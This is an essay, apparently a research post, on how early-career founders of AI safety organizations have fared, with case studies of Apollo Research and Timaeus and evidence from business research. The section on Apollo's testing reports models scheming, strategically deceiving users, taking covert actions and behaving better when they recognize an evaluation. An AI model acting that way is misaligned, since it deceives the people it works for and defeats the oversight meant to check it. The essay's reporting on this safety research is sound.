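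Coefficient Giving also looks for organizations that ought to exist and helps create them, and has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund their founders. It thinks many of the best candidates already work at the leading AI companies. The recipients it names for large new grants are similarly accomplished. They include Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, and Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner who is starting an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the institute twelve days after first talking to him.

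These grants show that Coefficient Giving has become much readier to seed organizations, but not that it has changed its mind about inexperienced founders. If anything, they fit Cotra's preference. Coefficient Giving says it is moving faster because AI is progressing rapidly and because it wants organizations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. It doesn't cite better results from its earlier seed grants. Its reasons may well be good, but they concern the disadvantages of waiting, not whether young founders do better or worse than Cotra thought.

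Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that many of its most important grantees didn't look promising at the start. He gave the example of the $250,000 it granted in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS. A funder that insisted on an experienced director would have rejected it. But Berger chose his example from grants that succeeded, and outsiders can't see how many other student projects looked the same in 2019.

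### Manifund's 53-fold return

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) makes the boldest claim about backing people early. It treats the $143,000 that four Manifund regrantors gave Timaeus in August 2023 like an investment in a startup. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution.

Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million. That is about 53 times the amount raised, so by this calculation the original $143,000 donation would now be worth $7.6 million. This exceeds the $5.2 million Manifund has budgeted for regranting since it began, and Manifund concludes that this one donation has paid for the rest of its regranting.

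Manifund states that it treats all the donations in a year as a single funding round and assumes Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself each year. The second assumption lets the money raised stand in for the value of the whole organization. If a startup sells a fifth of itself for $599,700 and later sells a fifth for $32 million, its valuation rises 53-fold, from about $3 million to $160 million.

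But the calculation leaves out how selling a share every year shrinks earlier investors' stakes. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the first investors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of their original stake, and their return would be 27-fold. The table below shows what the $143,000 would be worth under different assumptions.

| Share of Resolution's grant credited to Timaeus | Value if later sales don't shrink the stake | Value if Timaeus sells a fifth each year |
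|---|---|---|
| 50% | $19.1 million | $9.8 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.0 million |

If the stake shrinks in this way, the donation no longer covers the $5.2 million at Manifund's estimate of 20%. It would still do so at 50%, and Manifund calls 20% conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The result depends almost entirely on how much credit belongs to people who joined from elsewhere, and no market exists to determine that.

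A more basic problem is that later funding isn't impact. A company's high valuation is investors' estimate of its future profits, but the $160 million is money that Resolution will spend on research. It is far too early to know whether that research will succeed. If it fails, the grant will have been a large cost, yet Timaeus will still count as a 53-fold return by this method.

The later funders are also not independent judges of the first grant. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger funded Timaeus first, and two other regrantors then added money because of his endorsement, according to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*. Manifund (2025) also thinks that public comments by Hubinger and Ryan Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another backer of AI safety work. That fund gave $455,000 later the same year. Because each grant made the next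 easier to get, the final sum is a poor test of Hubinger's judgment.

It is also unclear what would have happened without the $143,000. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, says the money let the team start months earlier. That may be very valuable, and speed is one of the better arguments for regranting. But it means the donation bought a head start of some months, while the calculation credits it with a share of everything that followed.

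#### A list of successes

Manifund (2026) describes six successes from its regranting since 2023. Besides Timaeus, it lists Apollo Research; the newsletter ChinaTalk; a test of dangerous knowledge in AI models; the interpretability work of Joseph Bloom and the website Neuronpedia; and a $7,200 grant to the philosopher Rob Long. Long had been unsure whether to ask for money to study AI consciousness. The grant paid for five weeks of his time, and a year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

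Several of these grants made little difference to whether a beginner became independent. Manifund calls Long one of the world's leading experts in his subject, and Apollo had already raised $2 million from others. Bloom, who had been working alone for six months, is a better example. So is the test of dangerous knowledge, which a PhD student and an undergraduate developed.

Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the program was worthwhile, because a few big successes matter most in this kind of giving. The argument holds if one grant did more good than the whole program cost and none of the others did serious harm. But both conditions need evidence, and the value Manifund puts on its best grant comes from the 53-fold calculation.

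Even if a program's successes justify its total cost, they don't show how likely a newcomer is to succeed. The six grants on the list total about $740,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million. To learn whether early support usually works, a funder would have to rate what the other 86% of the money achieved. Manifund makes this easier than most funders do, because it publishes every regrant. One of its staff asked an AI model to rank the regrants in hindsight and chose the six from the model's top eight. Publishing the bottom of the ranking would be awkward for the people on it, but an anonymous count of the grants that led to nothing would be more informative than another success story.

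### What funders don't publish

None of these three funders has published results by grantees' experience when they applied or by whether they had a supervisor, which is the most important comparison for this debate. Coefficient Giving has not published how many of the organizations it seeded have closed, or what Cotra's complications were. Funders also say little about the people they rejected, some of whom must have joined an employer and done better there than they would have alone.

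Privacy explains part of this. Of the Long-Term Future Fund's 327 grantees, 52 asked it not to report their grants publicly. Those 52 received $1.41 million in all, but a funder can publish totals without naming anyone.

The fund's own files probably contain part of the answer. Because the fund raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022, some people received grants early that year while others with the same ratings applied a few months later and got nothing. Comparing where the two groups are now would come fairly close to a randomized experiment. However, FTX's collapse also made other money and jobs harder to find for the later applicants, and the fund's rating standards may have changed. The comparison would still be better evidence than anyone has now, and the fund's former managers are best able to produce it.

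## Which organizations founded by early-career researchers have lasted?

Funders haven't published how organizations founded by newcomers fared, but some are well enough known to examine directly. Whether they lasted is the easiest thing to check. An organization counts as lasting here if it still operates at least three years after its founding, or if its team and agenda continue inside a successor.

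The table covers organizations that started between 2021 and 2023, work on alignment or on closely related testing and forecasting, and have founders whose earlier careers are easy to establish. The last condition favors groups that did well. The table leaves out Cadenza Labs and Orthogonal, two small groups from the same period, because it is hard to trace what became of them.

| Organization | Started | Founders' experience at the time | First funding | Size and status, with latest date known |
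|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 2021 | A physics PhD, and an engineer with two years at an alignment institute | $10 million grant | 12 staff in August 2025, expanding in 2026 |
| Conjecture | Late 2021 | The head of a 30-person software firm, and two founders of an online AI collective | About $10 million from investors | At least 22 staff in early 2023; first chief executive left by 2026 |
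| Epoch AI | April 2022 | Led by a doctoral student | $1.96 million grant | 13 staff within a year; operating in 2026 |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | A new PhD in AI | — | Operating in 2025 |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | A new PhD in AI | — | Operating in 2026 |
| METR | 2022, as a team at the Alignment Research Center | A former OpenAI researcher | Money from its parent | Operating in 2026 |
| Leap Laboratories | 2023 | A PhD with several papers on interpretability | Seed grant | Operating in early 2025 |
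| Apollo Research | May 2023 | A doctoral student, a research engineer and a veteran startup manager | About $2 million in grants | About 40 staff in 2026 |
| Timaeus | October 2023 | Two physics graduates with business experience, a doctoral student and a tenured mathematician | $143,000 grant | Merged into Resolution in 2026 |

A dash means the size of the first grant is unclear. Some of these organizations work only partly on alignment. Epoch mostly studies trends in AI. According to the grant summary *Jessica Rumbelow*, Leap's founder planned to pay for long-term research by selling interpretability tools. METR, which tests what AI models can do, became independent of its parent in late 2023 and evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026).

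At least eight of the nine organizations have lasted, but this isn't a success rate, because a group that closed after six months would probably never have made the list. The two youngest cases are more useful for understanding how early-career founders last.

### Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn was still writing his doctoral thesis when he co-founded Apollo in May 2023. His CV shows he had spent the previous eleven months as a part-time research fellow at Epoch. He had also been a MATS fellow under Evan Hubinger. Hobbhahn's co-founder Lee Sharkey came from Conjecture, where he had been a research engineer, according to his MATS profile.

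Hobbhahn's *Announcing Apollo Research* (2023) introduced an organization founded to detect AI models that look aligned while pursuing other aims. Half its agenda was behavioral testing and half was interpretability, since a capable enough model might pass any behavioral test. The post named eight people. Hobbhahn admitted that this was an unusually large starting team, but many of them had worked together before and they all agreed on a fairly concrete plan. One soon left on good terms, leaving six technical staff and Chris Akin, the chief operating officer, who had spent more than 15 years helping startups grow and had expanded teams to over 75 people.

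#### Money and growth

Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a startup grant of $1,535,480 to Apollo. By the time Apollo asked Manifund's regrantors for more, it also had about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from others. The regrantors' comments on Apollo's application, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, show what informed funders thought of a young team before anyone knew how it would turn out.

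Hubinger wrote that if he were designing a new alignment organization, its agenda would be close to Apollo's. He disclosed that he had mentored Hobbhahn. He worried that Apollo might be growing too quickly and that a small outside group might not get access to the best models. Another commenter shared the worry about growth but had no idea how to judge it. Apollo replied that it had plenty of ideas but too few people to run experiments, that several of its staff had supervised others, and that it could always pause after one round of hiring.

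Redwood's founders were also confident about growth in 2021 and aimed to double in size every six months. Apollo's first expansion was nearly as fast. It grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, a doubling time of just over seven months (Apollo Research, 2024). Growth then slowed, with five hires in the second half of 2024 and a staff of around forty in 2026, according to Manifund.

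Apollo might have grown faster with more money. In 2023 its leaders thought they could usefully spend $5 million to $7 million in the first year and employ 15 to 30 people by the following June. They raised perhaps half of the $5 million and reached 15 employees. They thought the shortage hurt Apollo because fundraising took time from research and management, and some good candidates took jobs in industry when Apollo couldn't make an offer quickly. They were probably right. But Redwood, which started with about four times as much money, spent part of it on staff for whom it had no good project. Apollo had too little money to make that mistake on the same scale.

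#### What the first year taught its leaders

After a year, Apollo published a list of its own mistakes. For the first six months, it had kept its interpretability work private for fear of helping others build more capable AI, and losing outside feedback did more harm than it had expected. Although the team shared an office with colleagues who understood the project, the secrecy cut it off from most of the people who could have found flaws in the work.

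Apollo's projects were also too big. Its interpretability team tried to invent a new theoretical framework and a method based on it in about nine months, so it couldn't check the parts separately. The team moved to large models before it was sure the method worked on small ones, and the results were mostly negative. Another project aimed to show, from start to finish, how training could make a model deceptive. Apollo eventually narrowed this to a small part of the original question.

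A good research lead might have prevented these mistakes. Apollo's leaders talked informally to experts throughout, but they had no official advisers for the first nine months, which they came to regard as an error. By April 2024 their advisers were Tom McGrath, Owain Evans and Daniel Kokotajlo. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes regular calls with them as very helpful, and says the team had narrowed its projects and begun sharing work earlier. Apollo is not a neutral judge of its own improvement, but it identified specific problems within a year and said what it changed. Redwood's leaders took longer to reach similar conclusions, and had many more staff by then.

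#### Testing models for scheming

Apollo is best known for its work on scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from the people overseeing it. Its first demonstration, at the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, showed a language model strategically deceiving its user under pressure. In 2024 OpenAI let Apollo test the o1 model before release. Apollo found that several leading models could scheme to pursue a goal they had been given in a task.

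That finding affected how developers could argue that a model was safe. They can argue that it is unable to scheme, that it could do little harm by scheming, or that other safeguards would contain it. Apollo concluded that the first argument no longer worked for the best models. It recommended monitoring those models' written reasoning for signs of scheming, and shifted its research to the other two arguments.

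In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tested models for covert actions, such as withholding or distorting task-relevant information. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that they observed scheming-like behavior in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Such tests have since become harder to interpret. Apollo has found that models look more aligned when they reason about being overseen, so a good result may only show that the model recognized a test. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give Anthropic any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

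Apollo Research had demoted evaluations to its second priority by May 2026 (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). It now mainly studies whether and how scheming will arise in future models, since tests of today's models can't settle that. It has also tried to work more closely with developers. In a pilot with OpenAI that it described in November 2026, six evaluators spent four months following the training, testing and internal use of models.

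A government institute hired Apollo to build tests, and AI companies have repeatedly given it early access to their models, which is good evidence that its work is useful to somebody. But the companies control that access, and an evaluator that lost their cooperation could no longer do much of its work, however good that work was. METR, which does similar work, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

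#### From charity to company

Apollo began under a fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, and expected to leave within 6 to 12 months. It was still leaving in January 2026, when it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose.

Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and testing was growing too quickly for a nonprofit to meet. Investors led by the firm 50Y funded a separate product team, and Manifund guesses that they put in about $20 million. The team's main product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents and can block their actions before they happen.

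Hobbhahn had already written in the 2023 launch post that a for-profit structure was possible, but that trying to maximize profit from audits would create "obvious perverse incentives", and that ideally donors or governments would pay for everything. One of the Manifund regrantors also preferred that the organization stay a nonprofit.

The new company has some protection against those incentives. It reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put its mission first. They would hold a third of the seats on the current board of three or on a board of six, so they can object and persuade but can't outvote the rest. The first is Kokotajlo, who has advised Apollo since 2024, so he knows it well but is less of an outsider than someone new would be. Apollo's priority customers for its product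 include frontier AI companies, whose models it also evaluates. An honest evaluator can manage that conflict of interest, but it gives the directors a lot to monitor.

Apollo has lasted, but in a different form. Its founders planned a research group with two halves. The May 2026 update describes teams for scheming, monitoring and governance, and doesn't mention an interpretability team. Sharkey now leads interpretability research at the company Goodfire, where he continues work he was doing at Apollo in 2024 on splitting a model's parameters into simpler parts. That research agenda has therefore survived, even though Apollo's current teams don't show it.

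### Timaeus

Timaeus grew out of an idea from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician with a secure job at the University of Melbourne who had published dozens of articles on subjects such as algebraic geometry and mathematical physics. He proposed applying singular learning theory, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, to alignment. The theory relates what a system learns to the geometry of its possible settings and how well each performs. Two younger researchers, Jesse Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, explained to people in alignment how the theory might be useful, and in the summer of 2023 the group ran a conference with about 40 people in Berkeley and 140 online.

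#### The first grant

The conference produced a research agenda called developmental interpretability, based on the guess that a neural network acquires its important structures in distinct transitions during training. If that is right, researchers might be able to notice when a dangerous ability or value forms, instead of searching for it in the finished model.

In its Manifund proposal, the group asked for six months of funding to test that guess. It planned to look for transitions in several small models whose internal workings researchers already partly understood, check whether known structures formed at those points, and submit the results as papers. The group expected to know by the end whether the agenda was worth pursuing. It also planned a confidential study of whether the work could make AI more capable.

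This first grant was well designed because it funded work on a question that could have had a negative answer, in which case the funder would have lost $143,000 and half a year. Redwood's founders made much larger commitments before investigating their own question.

*Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) listed Murfet as research director when the organization launched that October. Hoogland, the executive director, had a master's degree in theoretical physics, had co-founded a health-technology startup, and had been through MATS with Hubinger as his mentor. Van Wingerden, who handled operations and money, had the same degree and had been chief technology officer of a trading firm. Gietelink Oldenziel was a doctoral student. Hubinger advised the group and was one of the four regrantors who had funded its first grant.

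#### What it found

Four months after the launch, Timaeus reported that the agenda looked viable, though its central guess had changed. In a language model with three million parameters, the researchers found distinct stages of development, including some that didn't show up in ordinary measures of training progress. But the changes weren't necessarily fast, and the researchers no longer predicted that all structure would form this way. They started using the term "developmental stages" instead of "phase transitions". They also said that two of the first papers had been mostly or entirely finished before Timaeus existed.

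The team then had six people, funding until October, and salaries well below the usual rate in AI safety. It described itself as "bottlenecked on senior researchers" who could set directions and lead projects, although Murfet had supplied the agenda and his research group was writing papers with the team. Evidently a professor with a full-time post elsewhere couldn't provide all the leadership that even six people needed.

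By early 2025, Timaeus had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year. It had applied its methods to models with billions of parameters, which resolved its main doubt about their practicality. It had not yet shown that the methods made any AI system safer. Two projects with the UK AI Security Institute were meant to start addressing this. One was about whether the theory could be used to detect when a model passes a test by memorizing answers, and the other was about whether it could be used to set limits on how far a stolen model can be compressed.

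Murfet joined Timaeus full time in early 2025. In his MATS profile, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he writes that he left academia to direct research there. He had tenure, so this was a serious commitment, and the younger founders had already spent more than a year building the organization. Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025.

#### The merger

The collaboration with the UK institute was one of the main reasons for the merger into Resolution in June 2026. Resolution named Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi of Timaeus among its founders. Resolution gets $108 million of its $160 million grant as a base, and the other $52 million only if hiring goes well and it needs the computing.

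Less than three years after its launch, Timaeus no longer exists under its own name, and a database of nonprofits might record it as closed. By the definition used here, it lasted, because most of its leaders and its agenda carried on with far more money. The younger founders took responsibility for raising money, hiring and keeping the organization going, but they did not succeed on their own. Someone with long research experience had a large part in deciding what to study. If anything, this supports dividing a founder's job between people who are ready for different parts of it.

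### Did every successful organization have an experienced co-founder?

Neel Nanda thought that successful organizations have a highly experienced co-founder. A reader offered Apollo as a counterexample, but Ryan Kidd replied that Akin was such a co-founder. Another reader objected that Nanda had meant experience in AI safety, and that Akin seemed to have none.

The exchange ended without an answer because "experience" can mean several things. The table below applies three of these meanings to the four organizations whose founders are best documented.

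| One of the founders had already... | Apollo | Timaeus | Redwood | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped run a business | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Led a research group outside alignment | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Led an alignment research group | No | No | No | No |

Nanda's claim is false in the strictest sense. None of the four organizations had a founder who had led an alignment group, yet Apollo and Timaeus have done well by most accounts, and Redwood eventually did too. In 2021 hardly anyone had led an alignment group, because so few had existed.

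Apollo, Timaeus and Conjecture each had a founder with experience of running a business, but Conjecture's leaders conceded that its early research was weak. Redwood had no such founder and recovered. Such experience is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, though Akin's probably helped Apollo a lot. Apollo did things that overloaded founders often neglect: it kept its spending within 2% or 3% of its budget, aimed always to have at least six months' money in hand, and could put new staff to work on core projects within a week or two.

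Adam Gleave, whom Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* identifies as the founder of FAR.AI, had just finished a doctorate at Berkeley, as had Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center for AI Safety. Hobbhahn was nearly at the same stage. Doctoral students usually spend several years choosing research questions under a supervisor who can object, but they don't normally lead a team. None of the nine organizations had a founding team whose only research experience was a fellowship of a few months, the background that worries critics most.

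Advisers shouldn't count as co-founders either. They can point out a bad plan, but they don't bear its consequences, and the founders can ignore them. Redwood had excellent advice about growing too fast and hired anyway. Apollo took its advisers more seriously, which may reflect its leaders' judgment as much as the advisers' experience. METR had stronger support than advisers could give, because it began as a team within an organization led by Paul Christiano, who had previously run alignment research at OpenAI. Its founder could build up a team before taking responsibility for a separate institution.

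Nanda's claim is more plausible if it means that at least one founder had already done demanding work, in research or management, for several years. Every organization in the first table seems to meet that standard. This doesn't show that experience matters, though, because the founders of groups that failed may have met it too. Somebody would have to find those groups and check.

### What survival can't show

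Suppose 100 groups start, 40 with an experienced co-founder and 60 without. If 30% of each kind last, 12 of the 30 survivors (40%) will have an experienced co-founder. If 50% of the groups with an experienced co-founder last but only 20% of the others do, 20 of the 32 survivors (63%) will have one.

The two percentages are meaningful only when compared with the 40% of groups that had an experienced co-founder at the start. People who argue from well-known organizations know roughly what the surviving groups look like, but nobody has counted all the groups that started. This survivorship bias can mislead both sides. Listing Apollo and Timaeus as proof that young founders succeed leaves out the young founders who didn't succeed, and noting that successful organizations had experienced people on the team leaves out the experienced teams that failed.

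The bias also affects the lessons people draw from decisions. Apollo launched with eight people and grew quickly, and it now looks like a good example of starting with a team that already works well together. If its money had run out in 2024, starting with the same eight people would look like an example of hiring too early. Apollo was also lucky to open in London a few months before the British government held its summit and set up an institute that needed outside help with testing. An equally able group with an equally sensible agenda might not have found such a customer.

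How long an organization lasts is a poor measure of its research quality. An organization survives as long as somebody pays for it, and donors and investors may keep paying because they like its leaders, share its strategy or don't want to admit a mistake. Conjecture was still operating after three years, even though it abandoned its first research agenda within a year. Timaeus, by contrast, had published a good deal by early 2024 but had only enough money to last until October.

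Closing isn't always a loss either. In 2023, when Redwood was shrinking and many people considered it a failure, Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that even on the worst interpretation it had produced a lot of talented safety researchers. He also thought one of its interpretability methods was an important step. Both points would still have been true if Redwood had shut down that year. Sharkey's career is a similar example, because Conjecture's interpretability work led to some of Apollo's, and Apollo's led to some of Goodfire's. But nearly every group trains someone, and those people might have learned more elsewhere, so defending a closed organization this way requires evidence about what its former staff went on to do.

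Predictions are more informative than lists made afterward. In the same essay, Hobbhahn named four young research organizations he found promising: Redwood, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and Epoch. All four were still operating in 2025. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the regrantors who funded Apollo, wrote in 2023 that he would bet on it to outperform most grants per dollar within two years, though he admitted that this would be very hard to measure. Both men seem to have judged well, but they were choosing among groups that already had founders, staff and some money, and were known to people who follow the field. A funder considering a six-page plan from two recent MATS fellows has much less evidence.

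## Do age and experience predict founders' success in business and science?

Business has better records than alignment because government offices register firms whether they succeed or fail. Researchers can therefore compare successful founders with everyone who started a firm.

### How old are successful founders?

*Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used administrative data on American firms, workers and owners to study 2.7 million people who started a company between 2007 and 2014 and went on to hire at least one employee. Their average age at founding was 42. For founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of companies, the average was 45, and the pattern was similar in high-technology industries.

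The average age of successful founders depends partly on how many people of each age start companies, so it can differ a lot from the age at which founders are most likely to succeed. Suppose 1,000 people aged 25 and 200 people aged 45 start companies, and 1% of the younger group and 3% of the older group succeed. Ten of the 16 successful founders are 25, so an investor who looked only at the successes would conclude that youth helps, even though the 45-year-olds were three times as likely to succeed.

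Azoulay and his co-authors also had data on failures, so they could calculate the chances of success directly. A 50-year-old founder was nearly twice as likely as a 30-year-old to have a runaway success. The gap is smaller at younger ages. Among people who start a company, a 40-year-old is only about 1.3 times as likely to succeed as a 25-year-old. According to Kellogg Insight, a 40-year-old is 2.1 times as likely as a 25-year-old to found a successful startup, but this is mostly because 40-year-olds found more startups of every kind (they make up 3.0% of founders, and 25-year-olds 1.7%). The 1.3 figure is more useful to a funder, whose applicants have already decided to start.

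Industry experience mattered more than that fifteen-year age difference. Founders who had worked for at least three years in the same narrow industry as their startup were 85% more likely to have a highly successful startup than founders with no experience in that industry.

Neither result shows that a particular founder would have done better by waiting. A 50-year-old usually gives up a good salary to start a company and may do so only for an unusually promising idea, while a 22-year-old gives up much less. The 50-year-old is also likely to have more savings and contacts. Similarly, people who are bad at a job often leave the industry within three years, so founders with three years' experience in it were probably better than average from the beginning.

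### Are AI startups an exception?

Recent figures on AI companies, by contrast, seem to favor younger founders. *25 is the new 30 when it comes to AI founders* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by the investment firm Antler that the average age of founders of AI companies worth over $1 billion fell from 40 in 2020 to 29 in 2024. Fridtjof Berge, an Antler co-founder, thinks AI tools let clever people depend less on contacts and industry knowledge, though he says it is probably too soon to be sure.

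Antler counted only founders who succeeded, so the fall in their age may just mean that many more young people started AI companies. Antler also runs a program for new founders and gains when more of them apply.

Antler's later research suggests that the answer depends on the kind of company. *European Founder Report 2026* (Klink, 2026) divides 33 European companies that started since 2020 and are already worth $1 billion into two groups. The founders of lean AI software companies were 31 on average when they started, while the founders of companies in defense, energy and advanced AI research were 37. Tech.eu's *Antler research reveals Europe's unicorn boom is masking an early-stage funding crisis* (2026) adds that 38.5% of the older group had PhDs, compared with 10% of the younger group. About 35% of the older group had worked at a big technology company or research lab, and none of the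 younger group had. So even among these successful founders, those whose companies depend on difficult research were more likely to have done research first. Most alignment organizations are more like those companies than like software companies.

One of Antler's comparisons does include companies that failed to raise further investment. Among European startups that had raised a first substantial round, the two best predictors of raising the next were having a founder who had worked at a fast-growing startup and having raised a lot in the first round. Only 9.3% of the companies that raised their first round in 2023 have raised the next one, so this is a demanding test, though it measures investors' approval.

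AI tools may also be changing which kinds of experience a founder needs. *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the tools increased new ventures most among founders without managerial experience or education, but improved the odds of getting venture capital most among those with a technical background. In China, *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that the tools helped people start their first company in areas with a lot of AI activity.

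Technical experience seems to have become more valuable to founders. Yan and Zhou (2026), in *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, followed about 950,000 American LinkedIn users. After the release of ChatGPT, people who had worked in research or engineering in industries that use AI heavily became more likely to start companies, while people without that background did not. The increase was larger for those with longer research experience, up to 14 years. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found that founders in industries that use AI heavily increasingly came from technical jobs and described their technical skills more than their ability to raise money.

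These studies suggest that AI can replace some of what founders used to learn by managing, but that it works best for people who already know their subject. But the studies measure who starts companies and who gets funding, and making companies easier to start could also produce more bad ones. If alignment follows the same pattern, newcomers can now draft contracts and budgets much sooner, but are no better at choosing a research question.

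### Does it help to have founded something before?

Marius Hobbhahn argued that a failed organization at least leaves its people with leadership experience. The closest test of this in business is *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010), which studied 8,753 founders of 3,796 American companies that received venture capital, mostly between 1986 and 2000. It counted a company as a success if it had gone public or filed to do so by the end of 2007.

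Founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with 22% for founders who had failed before and 21% for first-time founders. Founders seemed to learn almost nothing from failure that helped them take their next company public.

Selection alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose half of all founders have a 30% chance of success on every attempt, the other half have a 10% chance, and nobody learns anything. First-time founders then succeed 20% of the time. Three quarters of those who succeed belong to the abler half, so if they all try again, 25% succeed. A smaller share of those who fail belong to the abler half, so if they all try again, 19% succeed.

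The example also shows why the result for failed founders is hard to interpret. If they had learned nothing, they should have done slightly worse than first-timers, because failure is a sign of lower ability. They did about as well, so they may have learned something. But investors had chosen which of them to back again, and presumably chose the most promising. Learning and investors' choices would both raise the 22%, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

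When Gompers and his co-authors counted companies instead of individual founders, a previous failure looked a little more useful. Companies with a founder who had failed before succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 17% for first-timers. Among companies with the same investors, that gap shrank to about one percentage point, but the advantage of founders who had succeeded before didn't shrink.

#### What good investors add

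The investor's experience made a big difference to some founders. The table shows the estimated chance that a company goes public with an investor at the 75th percentile of experience and with one at the 25th.

| Founder's history | More experienced investor | Less experienced investor |
|---|---|---|
| First company | 21% | 14% |
| Failed before | 26% | 18% |
| Succeeded before | 32% | 32% |

Experienced investors may be better at picking unproven founders or better at helping them, and both explanations fit the table. Picking a founder who has already taken a company public takes no special judgment, and such founders probably need less help. Either way, the results of backing newcomers depend on who backs them, so a funder with little experience of alignment research shouldn't expect to do as well with first-time founders as one that knows the field well.

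Gompers and colleagues also separated good timing from good management. Of the computer companies started in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those started in 1985. Founders who had picked a good industry and year the first time were more likely to do so again, which suggests that timing is partly a skill. Apollo Research's good timing may also have been partly skill, if its founders foresaw the demand for tests of AI models.

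A reputation for good timing can itself help a founder succeed, because engineers, suppliers and customers prefer to deal with founders they expect to do well. This effect is probably stronger in alignment, where funders often follow one another. A founder who has succeeded once may raise money much more easily for a second organization, whether or not its research is good.

### Firms started by employees of leading companies

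Founders can also gain experience by working for someone else's company in the same industry. The early American car industry is a useful case because hundreds of carmakers started within a few years, when nobody had much experience making cars.

Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, traced the origins of 714 carmakers that had entered the industry by 1925. Former employees of other carmakers started 142 of them. These firms were 34% less likely to close in a given year than firms whose founders came from neither a carmaker nor another established business. Those near Detroit, where most of the leading companies were based, were even less likely to close. If the comparison firms each had a 20% chance of closing every year, a third would be left after five years, compared with about half of the firms that former car employees had started.

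Nine firms with founders from leading carmakers and the most starting capital did best, and were 87% less likely to close in a given year. The founders may have learned a lot at those carmakers, but they also had more money, which investors had presumably given to people who already looked impressive.

Experience in a related industry helped too. Established businesses that moved into cars were 37% less likely to close in a given year than the ordinary new firms. If they had made carriages, bicycles or engines, their risk was a further 30% lower, which made it about 56% lower than that of the new firms.

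Other industries show similar patterns. Agarwal and colleagues (2004) found that new firms survived longer if the founders' previous employer was more capable when they left. Chatterji (2009), in *Spawned with a silver spoon*, found that medical device companies whose founders had worked in the industry did better than other new entrants, mainly because of the founders' non-technical knowledge. Someone who leaves an established alignment group to start another may also gain more from having seen how it hires, plans and deals with funders than from knowing its latest methods.

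#### Did they learn, or were they already good?

Cabral and Wang (2010), in *Spin-offs*, offer another explanation for these results. In their model, some people are good at running a firm and others aren't, and this never changes. People learn which kind they are only by working in the industry. Those who find they are good leave and start firms. Some of the others do too, but only when their employer is about to close. Firms that come out of healthy companies therefore last longer than firms started by outsiders, even though experience didn't make their founders any better at running a firm.

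The records of early carmakers fit the model. Firms whose founders had left a surviving company lasted longer than those whose founders had left a dying one. In 1913, for instance, Frederick Chandler, the top designer at Lozier, left with several executives and started his own company, which was making 20,000 cars a year by 1927. Lozier had never made more than about 600 a year, and stopped production in 1914.

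Newcomers have more reason than funders to care whether founders learned their skills at their old jobs or already had them. In either case, a funder can favor people who have worked at a good organization, because their record predicts success. A newcomer wants to know whether working there would improve their own chances. On Cabral and Wang's account, it wouldn't make them more able. It would still show them whether they were suited to founding anything, which is worth knowing before they take responsibility for other people's jobs.

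Lozier also illustrates how a founder's departure can hurt the company they leave, which studies of founders can easily miss. The model predicts that all but the strongest companies become more likely to close when a talented employee leaves to start a firm, and the car data supported this. Alignment organizations may be particularly vulnerable because many depend on one or two people who can supervise everyone else.

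A talented employee can instead start something new without leaving. Natarajan Balasubramanian and Mariko Sakakibara compared new units inside existing American firms with firms that former employees had started in the same industry. According to the Strategic Management Society's *SMJ study highlights how new establishments of parent firms outperform spinouts*, the new units were generally larger and grew faster. Established firms may keep their best ideas for themselves, and they can give a new unit far more money. But they also closed disappointing units quickly because they had other uses for the staff and money, which is an advantage over an independent organization that has no other projects.

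### Do scientists do their best work young?

Great discoveries by physicists in their twenties, which some people cite in favor of early independence, have become rarer. Benjamin Jones, who also worked on the study of founders' ages, found in *Age and Great Invention* (2010) that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors were about six years older when they did their famous work at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. Those in the later group started later and didn't make up for it by staying productive longer.

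In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones attributed this to how much each generation has to learn before it can add anything new. As knowledge grows, researchers study for longer, specialize more narrowly and rely more on colleagues. American patent records fit this account, since inventors' age at first patent, specialization and team size all rose over time.

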